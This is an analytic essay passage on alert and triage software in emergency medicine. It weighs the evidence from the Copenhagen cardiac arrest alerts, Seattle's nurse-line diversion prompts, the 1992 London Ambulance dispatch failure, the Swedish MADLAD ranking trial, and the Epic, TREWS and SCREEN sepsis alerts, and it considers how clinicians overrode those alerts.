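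On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared. When the alert was suppressed, they recognised it 22 seconds after it would have appeared, so most dispatchers were about to reach the same conclusion anyway. A later study by Byrsell and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues also summarise, found a similar lead, with a median recognition time of 72 seconds for the model and 94 for dispatchers. A lead of 20 seconds is short, and a dispatcher can use it up by asking one more question about the patient's breathing.

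It is harder to test whether dispatchers distrusted the model, because the trial did not measure trust. Blomberg and colleagues point to research on other decision support tools, which clinicians call useful but seldom use. The trial's design may have damaged trust. The software hid about half of the alerts and the servers were down for a quarter of all calls, so dispatchers could infer almost nothing from the absence of an alert.

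The idea that more training would have helped is also a guess, though the researchers have some grounds for it. They gave dispatchers a protocol for responding to alerts and say that, in hindsight, they should have provided more education. The trial did not compare dispatchers with more and less training, so its results cannot settle the question.

Some of the difficulty comes from the calls. In the 2023 follow-up, the model tended to miss arrests when the caller described the symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues list much the same obstacles for human call-takers. These obstacles explain why the model failed to issue alerts better than they explain why dispatchers ignored them. Still, a dispatcher who has just heard that the patient is breathing normally has a reason to doubt an alert, even when it is correct.

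The model's short lead over dispatchers has the best support of these explanations, and together with the ceiling it accounts for much of the result. If dispatchers already recognise most of the arrests that a model can detect, and do so within half a minute of the model, training them to follow its alerts can add only a little.

### Call-taking since the trial

Research has advanced little since then. Lee and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18. Only two were randomised trials: the Copenhagen trial and one on ranking patients when ambulances were scarce. Eleven studies developed new models, but none tested its model on independent data or checked whether the model's probabilities were accurate.

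One of the eleven models was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the call-centre specialists. It over-triaged less often, meaning it rated fewer patients as more urgent than they turned out to be (31.1% against 45.7%). But it under-triaged more often (8.1% against 6.7%), which is the opposite and usually more dangerous error, so whether the model is an improvement depends on R.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support widespread use, but some cities had already started using it. A *Seattle Times* investigation, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), found that software from the Danish company Corti has been prompting Seattle's dispatchers during live calls since December 2023. Danish research had shown that Corti's software could detect cardiac arrest faster than dispatchers, but with more false positives. Seattle uses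 the live prompts for a different purpose. The software monitors all 911 medical calls and, when a call seems minor, suggests sending the caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of dispatching an ambulance straight away.

In Seattle, a false prompt to divert a caller to the nurse line is worse than a missed one, because it can leave a seriously ill person waiting when the city's usual ambulance response times do not apply. The reverse is true in Copenhagen, where a false alarm sends a physician to someone who does not need one. Suppose wrongly diverting a caller is 28 times worse than sending a needless ambulance. By the threshold rule, the software should then suggest a diversion only if the probability that the problem is minor exceeds 28/29, or about 97%.

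Diverting a caller wrongly can be dangerous even without AI. In 2022, before the prompts began, a retired woman, Pamela Hogan, called 911 and was on the nurse line's list for more than ten hours. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment, and her estate is suing.

Seattle's dispatchers can reject the prompts, and the Fire Department told Beekman that it does not penalise those who do. Even so, the department says diversions to the nurse line rose by 32% (Corti had announced 50%). If the prompts caused the rise, they influenced Seattle's dispatchers much more than Copenhagen's. One possible reason is that Seattle had more room for change, since nine in ten of the flagged arrests in Copenhagen needed no prompt.

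Seattle had shown, at most, that prompts change what dispatchers do. Diversions rose, but that does not show that the right callers were diverted, and the department had no figures on how callers fared. Michael Sayre, its medical director and apparently a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped that dispatchers would use the nurse line at more consistent rates, but they did not. He still said that the city had validated that the system "can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls.

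Callers did not know about this, and the city never reviewed the software under its surveillance ordinance. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that a city technology officer warned the Fire Department in 2019 about bias in such systems and recommended a plan for telling the public. Her advice apparently had little effect. After the newspaper's investigation, a council member, Rob Saka, insisted that "humans must be in the loop", according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026), but a dispatcher already handled every call. City officials are also considering tracking how long callers wait for ambulances, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026). That would be more useful because it would reveal at least some of the harm from wrong diversions.

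In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, software goes further and answers non-emergency calls itself. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* describes Ava, a voice assistant that has handled more than 220,000 of these calls since 2024. Ava takes reports of things like noise and fireworks, and it transfers callers to a human dispatcher immediately if it identifies an emergency. Callers can also ask for a person. A second tool, Cora, gives dispatchers notes and suggested questions during 911 calls but does not speak to callers. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* reports that people still answer every 911 call in the county.

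When Ava takes down the details of a badly parked car, it is close to executing a fixed routine, but it has to use judgement to decide whether the caller has an emergency. If it transfers the call, a dispatcher can correct a false alarm within seconds. If it does not, the call ends like any other report, and a dispatcher may not look at it until later. The dispatcher then has nothing to reject, like the user of an AED that gives no prompt.

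The number of calls Ava has handled doesn't show how often it misses a hidden emergency. If one call in 1,000 were a hidden emergency and Ava caught 95% of them (both figures chosen for illustration), it would have missed 11 of the 220 emergencies so far. The old arrangement was also risky. Non-emergency callers could wait 10 to 15 minutes because the dispatchers who took their calls also answered 911, and a caller with a hidden emergency could be left waiting in that queue. A fair comparison would count both the delays caused by Ava's misses and the delays caused by the queue.

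### Coaching CPR from a script

Machines may be more useful after someone has recognised the arrest. The guidelines already specify where, how hard and how fast to press on the chest. A coach who passes on these steps is mostly executing, and software does not get flustered or have to dispatch an ambulance at the same time.

UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, an AI agent that researchers built from dispatchers' training materials. They first tested general models such as ChatGPT and Claude on simulated emergencies. On average, these gave 90% of the basic steps but only 70% of the more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions, while ChatCPR gave every step in the same scenarios. The general models' omissions show that software can go wrong even with a fixed script, by leaving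 parts of it out.

The researchers then compared ChatCPR with dispatchers, using recordings of 12 real 911 calls. ChatCPR met 100% of the basic criteria and 99% of the advanced ones, while the dispatchers met 85% and 63%.

The test favoured the software. In all 12 calls a dispatcher had already given CPR instructions, so the hardest judgement had already been made. ChatCPR also worked from recordings, whereas the dispatchers had been talking to frightened people in real time. The researchers scored the instructions against a checklist and did not measure whether bystanders pressed harder or patients survived. They call the software a proof of concept, meant to support dispatchers, and say it needs trials in real conditions. They add that it is unclear how far the legal protection for bystanders who give CPR covers those who follow an AI system's instructions.

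The Copenhagen figures suggest that coaching deserves such a trial. Dispatchers recognised 600 of the 654 arrests but began CPR instructions in only 414 calls. At least 186 recognised arrests therefore went without instructions, more than three times the 54 additional arrests that dispatchers would have recognised by following every alert. Some of the callers who received no instructions could not have followed them anyway. Of all 654 callers, 25 could not reach the patient, but nearly nine in ten were at the patient's side.

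## Choosing who gets the next ambulance: London in 1992 and Sweden from 2021 to 2024

Once a dispatcher knows a caller needs an ambulance, someone still has to choose which vehicle to send and, when vehicles run short, which patient waits. On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service, which covered about 6.8 million residents, gave most of this work to a new computer system. The service gave up full automation the next afternoon. South West Thames Regional Health Authority, which oversaw the service, appointed an independent team to find out why and published the team's findings as *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

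### What London automated

Under the old system, a call-taker wrote the details on a form and looked up the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form across the control room, where an allocator chose an ambulance using radio reports and notes on each vehicle. Everyone who gave evidence agreed that this was inefficient.

The service wanted the new software to propose the nearest available ambulance for most calls. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could send it without consulting an allocator. Formally the software only advised, but in practice it came close to deciding, much like an AED that tells a passer-by to press the button. From 26 October the control room used only the allocations that the software proposed, and call-takers had no separate picture of the fleet to check them against.

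To send the nearest free ambulance, the software needed to know where every ambulance was and whether it was free. A radio tracking system supplied the positions, and crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. Both often went wrong. The radio had black spots, and its channels were overloaded at shift changes. Crews who were busy with a patient pressed the wrong button or none, and some took a different vehicle from the one the software had assigned. Until October 1992, a mistake in a formula also hid every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. The inquiry believed that missing or false data of this kind caused most of the wrong allocations. Someone could often have checked a vehicle's position and status by calling the crew on the radio.

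### How the errors multiplied

When the full system started at 7 a.m., there were few calls and staff could cope with its mistakes. As calls increased, each error began to cause others. If a crew had dropped off its patient but the signal that it was free never arrived, the software counted that ambulance as busy and assigned one farther away, which left fewer vehicles for the next caller. If the expected sequence of signals was incomplete, the software could also put an emergency that a crew had already dealt with back on the waiting list. Failed signals produced error messages for staff to sort out, and uncorrected messages generated more, until the lists were scrolling off the top of the screen.

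The growing lists slowed the system down, as did the search for ambulances, which took longer the farther away they were. While patients waited, people rang back to ask where the ambulance was. Too few staff were answering the phones, and the average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes. Frustration may have made crews less careful about pressing the buttons in order or taking the assigned vehicle, which would have made the data even worse. At one point someone cleared the queue of error messages to speed up the system, and this probably left more emergencies without an ambulance.

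Two days after the launch, the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992). The inquiry's figures do not support this. On both days the service carried fewer emergency patients than its daily average for that October, and the extra calls were mostly duplicates or came from people ringing back. The computer had not broken down either, and the inquiry concluded that overall it "did what it had been designed to do".

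### What staff could no longer do

In the weeks before the launch, staff had worked with the same software and the same faults. They managed because the system printed each call on paper, and an allocator, a radio operator and a despatcher worked together on each of London's three divisions. They could correct a vehicle's status by hand and override a bad proposal.

For the launch, managers took away the paper records, seated the allocators apart from the radio operators and ran the whole city as one area. They also told staff to keep voice radio to a minimum. This helped more electronic messages get through to the ambulances, but without voice contact, staff did not correct the software when it sent the wrong ambulance or sent several to the same address.

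By 4 November the control room had gone back to printing calls and having staff choose which vehicle to send. Shortly after 2 a.m. that day the system crashed, because a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out. The standby computer did not take over, since the supplier had never set it up to work with the printers. Staff listened to the call tapes to make sure they had missed nobody, then switched to pen and paper. There was little disruption, partly because it was a quiet time of night. The crash did far less damage than the software had done while running as designed, probably because staff could see that the system had stopped and knew how to work without it.

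### Who answered for the failure

Publicity at the time suggested that the October breakdown might have led to 20 deaths. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service for a death in any of them. It is hard to prove that a patient died because an ambulance was late, so the delays may still have harmed people.

Jim Harris, the chairman of the service's board, resigned as the report came out, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*. In a radio interview summarised in Learning on Screen's archive record *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), he accepted responsibility for the board's failure to deliver. He added that the board had questioned the managers, who had assured it that the system and staff were ready.

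The inquiry found that formal accountability looked secure, but that the board had neither received nor sought enough information to do its job. For example, the chief executive had set the original deadline without discussing it with the board, which did not know that potential suppliers had challenged the date. Managers kept blaming ambulance crews for deliberately misusing the equipment, but the inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought it would have been one cause among many. Hansard (1993) records Bottomley telling Parliament that the report had found "a series of failures on all sides".

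The inquiry found little wrong with the idea of automation and recommended building up to it in stages over as long as four years. At first, human allocators would treat the software's proposals only as suggestions. Once everyone had total confidence in the proposals, call-takers could act on them directly, but only if the ambulance was, say, within ten minutes of the patient.

### Ranking low-priority patients in Sweden

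Nearly thirty years later, a Swedish trial gave software a much smaller role. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, *PLOS Medicine*, March 2026) reports on the trial, called MADLAD, which ran in Uppsala and Västmanland from February 2021 to December 2024. The two regions have about half a million people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. The trial covered only adults whom a nurse had already judged to need an ambulance without lights and sirens. Their median age was 77.

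When two or more of these patients were waiting as an ambulance came free, the dispatcher selected them on the screen and pressed a button, which randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In one group, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. In the other, it calculated the scores but hid them. In both groups, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had assessed the patients and chose who got the ambulance. The trial's entry in a public register, Uppsala University Hospital's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*, describes staff as "encouraged but not required to comply" with the ranking.

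### The judgements that came before the ranking

Dispatchers had to exclude some situations before they pressed the button. They excluded calls that had come in more than 30 minutes apart, so the software did not have to weigh a much longer wait against a higher risk. They also excluded situations in which the choice depended on the patients' locations, which were central to what London had tried to automate, or on conditions at the scene. For example, a patient lying outdoors may get dangerously cold, while another may already have a nurse with them. A service that wanted the software to choose alone would have to automate these judgements too.

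The ranking also depended on the nurses, because most of the model's 2,367 inputs were answers and words that staff entered during the call. The model used its inputs to estimate the probabilities of four outcomes, which Spangler and colleagues combined into one score.

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| The crew finds a problem with airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness on arrival | 4 |
| The ambulance takes the patient to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 |
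| The crew gives treatment, such as medication or oxygen, or alerts the hospital in advance | 1 |
| The patient enters hospital within 72 hours or dies within 30 days | 1 |

An invented example shows how much the weights matter, assuming that the score is a simple weighted sum. Patient A's probabilities for the four outcomes, in the order of the table, are 20%, 10%, 50% and 60%. Patient B's are 35%, 15%, 30% and 30%. The scores are then

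A: 4 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 2.1

B: 4 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 2.3

and the software marks B. If all four outcomes counted equally, A would score 1.4 and B 1.1, and the software would mark A. The predictions are the same in both cases. A is more likely to end up in hospital or die, while B is more likely to be in trouble when the crew arrives, and the weights settle which of these matters more.

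Spangler and colleagues chose the weights so that the score would behave like the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a widely used scale that gives points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. They did not ask anyone whose needs should come first. Following NEWS is sensible in that doctors have tested it thoroughly, but it favors patients who are unstable now. Admission and death also share a single weight, so a patient who will probably die within a month scores no higher on that item than one who is equally likely to spend a night in hospital. This may be right, since a faster ambulance cannot prevent every death, but it is a choice about priorities, and experts disagree about such choices in other settings, including battlefield triage.

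### What the ranking changed

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, calculated from the first vital signs taken after the call. They also counted ties as correct. The table shows the results for the 1,245 situations in the trial, 585 with the ranking hidden and 660 with it shown, along with three estimates.

| Who chose | Share of choices that were correct |
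|---|---|
| Nobody: random choice (estimate) | 55.7% |
| Dispatcher, ranking hidden | 62.5% |
| Dispatcher, ranking shown | 68.3% |
| Software when its confidence was high, dispatcher when it was low (estimate) | 71.8% |
| Software every time (estimate) | 72.2% |

Showing the ranking therefore led to about one more correct choice in every 17 situations. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the interval only just reaches no effect. The result is even less certain than this interval implies, because the researchers filled in missing vital signs with statistical estimates that involve chance. They say that rerunning this step with a different random seed can change whether the result is statistically significant.

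The researchers also stopped the trial before reaching the 1,500 situations they had calculated they needed, because one of them had to include the study in a doctoral thesis. Stopping for this reason is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, but the smaller sample left more uncertainty. A modest benefit seems likely, since the gain was close to the 5 points the researchers had expected from pilot data. The main measure was only whether the sickest patient went first, so any effect on patients' recovery is unknown.

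### How far dispatchers followed it

Alerts during emergency calls in Copenhagen barely changed what dispatchers did, but the Swedish ranking had a large effect. When the ranking was hidden, dispatchers chose the patient with the highest risk score in 54.0% of situations, not much more often than chance would give with two or three patients waiting. When they could see it, they chose that patient in 80.9%. The ranking seems to have changed about 27 choices in every 100, for a net gain of about 6 correct ones. Many of the changes must have made no difference by this measure or cancelled each other out.

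Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated the request when the software hid the ranking, because more situations ended up in the group that saw it than chance would easily explain. Dispatchers also acted faster with the ranking, taking a median of 96 seconds from pressing the button to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 without it. The ranking may have settled discussions sooner, or dispatchers may have discussed the patients less. The second would be a concern, since discussion was the main check on the software.

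The coloured confidence mark made almost no difference to whether dispatchers followed a suggestion. They followed 81.7% of the high-confidence suggestions and 80.3% of the low-confidence ones. Yet the mark carried useful information, since 78.5% of the high-confidence suggestions were correct, compared with only 67.4% of the low-confidence ones.

The researchers then estimated that if dispatchers had always followed the suggestion, correct choices would have risen from 68.3% to 72.2%. The odds ratio compared with the group that had no ranking would have been 1.56. Dispatchers rejected the suggestion in about 126 of 660 situations, and following it every time would have produced about 26 more correct choices, so by this measure their overrides made decisions worse on balance.

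Comparing patients by NEWS may favour the software for two reasons. First, a nurse may have had a good reason for an override that NEWS does not record, such as severe pain. Second, when a dispatcher overrode the suggestion, the patient the software had chosen waited longer, and crews usually took that patient's vital signs later. If the patient got worse while waiting, the software's choice looks better than it was at the time.

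Spangler and colleagues want to find out how to build trust in such tools so that staff follow them more closely. Another option is to let the software choose only when its confidence is high, which they estimate would have done almost as well as following it every time (71.8%) and left about half of the choices to dispatchers. But those dispatchers could see the ranking, so the estimate does not show how well they would choose without it.

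### Why mistakes spread in London

A wrong allocation in London sent an ambulance to the wrong place, which made the next allocation harder. The Swedish ranking relied on notes about the patients, so a misleading note might put the wrong patient first, but that error did not affect the notes about the next group.

The Swedish data also had quality problems, which an update corrected in May 2019, before the trial began, according to Vinnova's *EMDAI*, a project summary from Sweden's innovation agency. During the trial, a committee monitored whether the risk scores still matched patients' later vital signs, and the researchers retrained the model in December 2021 when its accuracy seemed to be at risk. London's managers also had warnings. On launch day, 81 reported faults were unresolved, including two in a category that meant severe degradation of the service, and nobody had tested how the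 whole system would cope with imperfect data.

The Swedish trial also put patients at much less risk. London's system took over dispatch for the whole city in a day, including the most urgent calls. The Swedish software ranked only patients with less urgent needs, and dispatchers typically kept an ambulance in reserve for emergencies. The trial offers limited support for Spangler and colleagues' suggestion that similar tools may be safe to try on higher-risk patients. Even if dispatchers had always followed the software, it would have been wrong in more than a quarter of situations, and such a mistake would do more harm if one of the patients could not wait.

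The Swedish trial hid the software's ranking in nearly half of its situations, which kept dispatchers in practice at choosing without it. If the software had failed, they could have continued that way. A service that always showed the ranking would lose this advantage and might need to hide the ranking occasionally or run drills.

In 1992, the London Ambulance Service's fallback was a standby computer that nobody had properly tested. Its dispatch system failed again on New Year's Day 2017. The service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes several layers of contingency plans for IT failures and other emergencies, often with support from other ambulance services.

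## Sepsis alerts on hospital wards

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a major cause of death in US hospitals. No single test confirms it. A blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from a blood sample, usually takes a day or more, and warning signs such as fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion have many other causes. Doctors may still disagree about whether a patient had sepsis after the patient has gone home, whereas an ambulance crew usually finds out within minutes whether a patient is as ill as the dispatcher thought.

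Waiting for certainty is dangerous, because patients who get antibiotics early are more likely to survive. But treating everyone who might have sepsis also does harm. Antibiotics promote bacterial resistance and can lead to infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. Intravenous fluids, another standard treatment, can build up in the lungs of a patient whose kidneys are failing.

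The same uncertainty affects studies of sepsis alerts, because researchers have to decide afterwards who had sepsis. A common definition, Sepsis-3, requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers who work from hospital records count an infection as suspected if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody treated a patient with sepsis, these researchers therefore don't count that patient as a case, and they don't record a miss if the alert failed to identify them.

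### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

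One of their measures was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

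With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%) and missed the other 1,709. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model did better than chance, but a ward could hardly rely on it.

Even the one-in-eight figure overstates how much the alert helped, because doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. If those are the patients an alert could have helped, there was one such patient for every 38 flagged stays. The cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen had the same limitation, because dispatchers recognised most of the flagged arrests without them.

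Epic replied in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would find none of the 1,709 missed patients and would lose some of the 843 the model identified. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about which patients had sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition of sepsis, but says that the definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful on a ward.

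The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a comment from October 2026, reports that one measure of the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. It fell to 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would be most useful.

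Results elsewhere were similar on average but varied widely between hospitals. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools found a pooled AUC of 0.65 across 922,754 patients. The model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that random alerts in two county emergency departments would have had specificity similar to the model's.

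### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

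To compare the four systems, the researchers chose a threshold for each that would catch 60% of its sepsis cases. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, or about one in every four to eight.

These figures count each patient once, at the first alert, and cover the whole stay, but a nurse needs to know whether a patient needs attention now. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found the same gap at another health system. The new version's AUC was 0.86 for whole hospital stays but 0.62 for individual predictions, with roughly 24 false alerts for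 every true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Whether 24 false alerts for every true one is too many depends on what staff must do in response. By the threshold rule, giving antibiotics after every alert makes sense only if missing a case is more than 24 times worse than treating someone needlessly. If the alert only sends a nurse to check the patient for two minutes, a false alarm does much less harm, so the same alert may be worth having.

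### TREWS and its prompt responders

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which has better published results. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study of clinicians who used TREWS, reports that the developers made the software wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, in response to clinicians' feedback. Clinicians could open an alert, see the reasons for it and record whether the patient had sepsis.

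| | Epic, original version | Epic, second version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where tested | Michigan | Four health systems | Five hospitals |
| Hospital visits | 38,455 | 227,091 | 469,419 |
| Visits with sepsis | 7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 82% |
| All visits flagged | 18% | about 5% to 19% | 6.7% |
| Flagged visits per true case | about 8 | 4 to 8 | about 4 |

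The studies defined sepsis differently and had different mixes of patients, so the table compares the systems only roughly. TREWS's developers also helped evaluate it, whereas outside researchers tested Epic's system.

Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those evaluations, a total of 10,644 patients. Only about half of these patients met the study's definition of sepsis when researchers later reviewed the records. The thousands who did not probably include both patients treated for sepsis they did not have and real cases that the definition missed, but the study does not show how many there were of each.

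Adams and colleagues (2022) then examined whether responding quickly to alerts was associated with survival. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and that the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they got antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

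Lower mortality among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly does not prove that TREWS saved lives, because how quickly clinicians responded determined which group each patient was in. A gap could appear even if the alert had no effect. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 1,000 have a confusing illness and 20% die. Doctors promptly confirm the alert for 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. The prompt group then has 1,200 patients and 160 deaths (13.3%), and the late group has 800 patients and 140 deaths (17.5%). Mortality is 4.2 points lower in the prompt group, even though prompt confirmation did not change any patient's chance of survival.

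Clinicians at Johns Hopkins were more likely to dismiss an alert on a patient with sepsis if the patient lacked the typical symptoms or was more severely ill in other ways, or if the alert came in the evening or at night. Adams and colleagues adjusted for such differences where the records showed them. But Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, points out in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that records leave out a lot of what clinicians notice, such as how patients answer questions or walk. These observations can affect how fast a doctor acts and how well the doctor expects the patient to do.

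The comparison also lacks a group without alerts. A doctor who would have recognised the sepsis anyway still counts as a prompt responder. The October 2026 comment on the Epic model calls the TREWS evidence a "trial" that showed reduced mortality, but nobody randomised the patients or the wards.

### What randomised trials add

Few studies of sepsis alerts measure what happens to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alerts in emergency care, found that only three of its 11 studies did so. The largest randomised test is the SCREEN trial, which Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024).

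SCREEN ran on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals and used a much simpler alert than Epic's or TREWS. The alert triggered when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of wards start the intervention at different times, in random order. The software at first recorded alerts on all the wards but hid them. It then began showing them on five more wards about every two months, until all the wards had them.

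Critical Care Reviews gives the detailed results for the 60,055 patients in the analysis.

| | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Emergency call for a collapse ("code blue") | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| Started kidney dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
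| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

In the first row, almost the same share of patients died in both groups, yet the adjusted risk was 15% lower with alerts. The adjustment matters because wards switched to visible alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the patients with visible alerts mostly came later and differed from the others. On admission, 11.8% of them had Covid, compared with 5.2% of the others. If they would otherwise have died more often, similar death rates could hide a benefit. But the estimate of that benefit depends on how well a statistical model separates the effect of the alert from everything else that changed in those hospitals between 2019 and 2021.

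In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician argues that the trial should not change what hospitals do. He objects that it counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died on day 60 would count as a survivor. He also sees signs of overtreatment in the dialysis, code blue and *C. difficile* figures. Those figures come from the same kind of adjustment as the mortality result, so it would be inconsistent to accept the reduction in deaths and dismiss the harms.

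The alerts changed care. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when it was hidden. With visible alerts, 80.8% started antibiotics at some point on the ward, compared with 72.2% with hidden alerts. SCREEN therefore gives better evidence than the TREWS study that an alert can affect patients, for good or ill. It does not show that a more complicated model would do better than three simple signs.

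Smaller trials have mostly measured how quickly patients were treated. The August 2026 review describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. In a trial in Thailand, alerts raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median time fell by only four minutes. Both results cover patients who had sepsis, so they do not show how many patients without it got antibiotics unnecessarily.

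*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review from October 2026, also found mixed results. One randomised trial of machine learning alerts reported lower mortality and shorter stays, while another found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. A trial listed on the ISRCTN register tests a different approach, paging clinicians only when a flagged patient seems likely to get the first steps of treatment late. This would focus alerts on patients like the 183 in Michigan, whose doctors had not yet acted.

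### Nurses who doubted the alert

At UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, an alert flagged one of Melissa Beebe's patients for sepsis. Beebe, an oncology nurse, was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. In *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, she says that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this exposed him to a risk of infection and added to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

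UC Davis disputes her account of the rules. It says drawing blood after an alert is recommended but not required, and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". But it also says a nurse who disagrees should use her judgement and contact the physician. A nurse on a busy shift could easily take that to mean she needs permission.

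Scientific American reports that Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused to give intravenous fluids to a patient his hospital's system had flagged. The patient was an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

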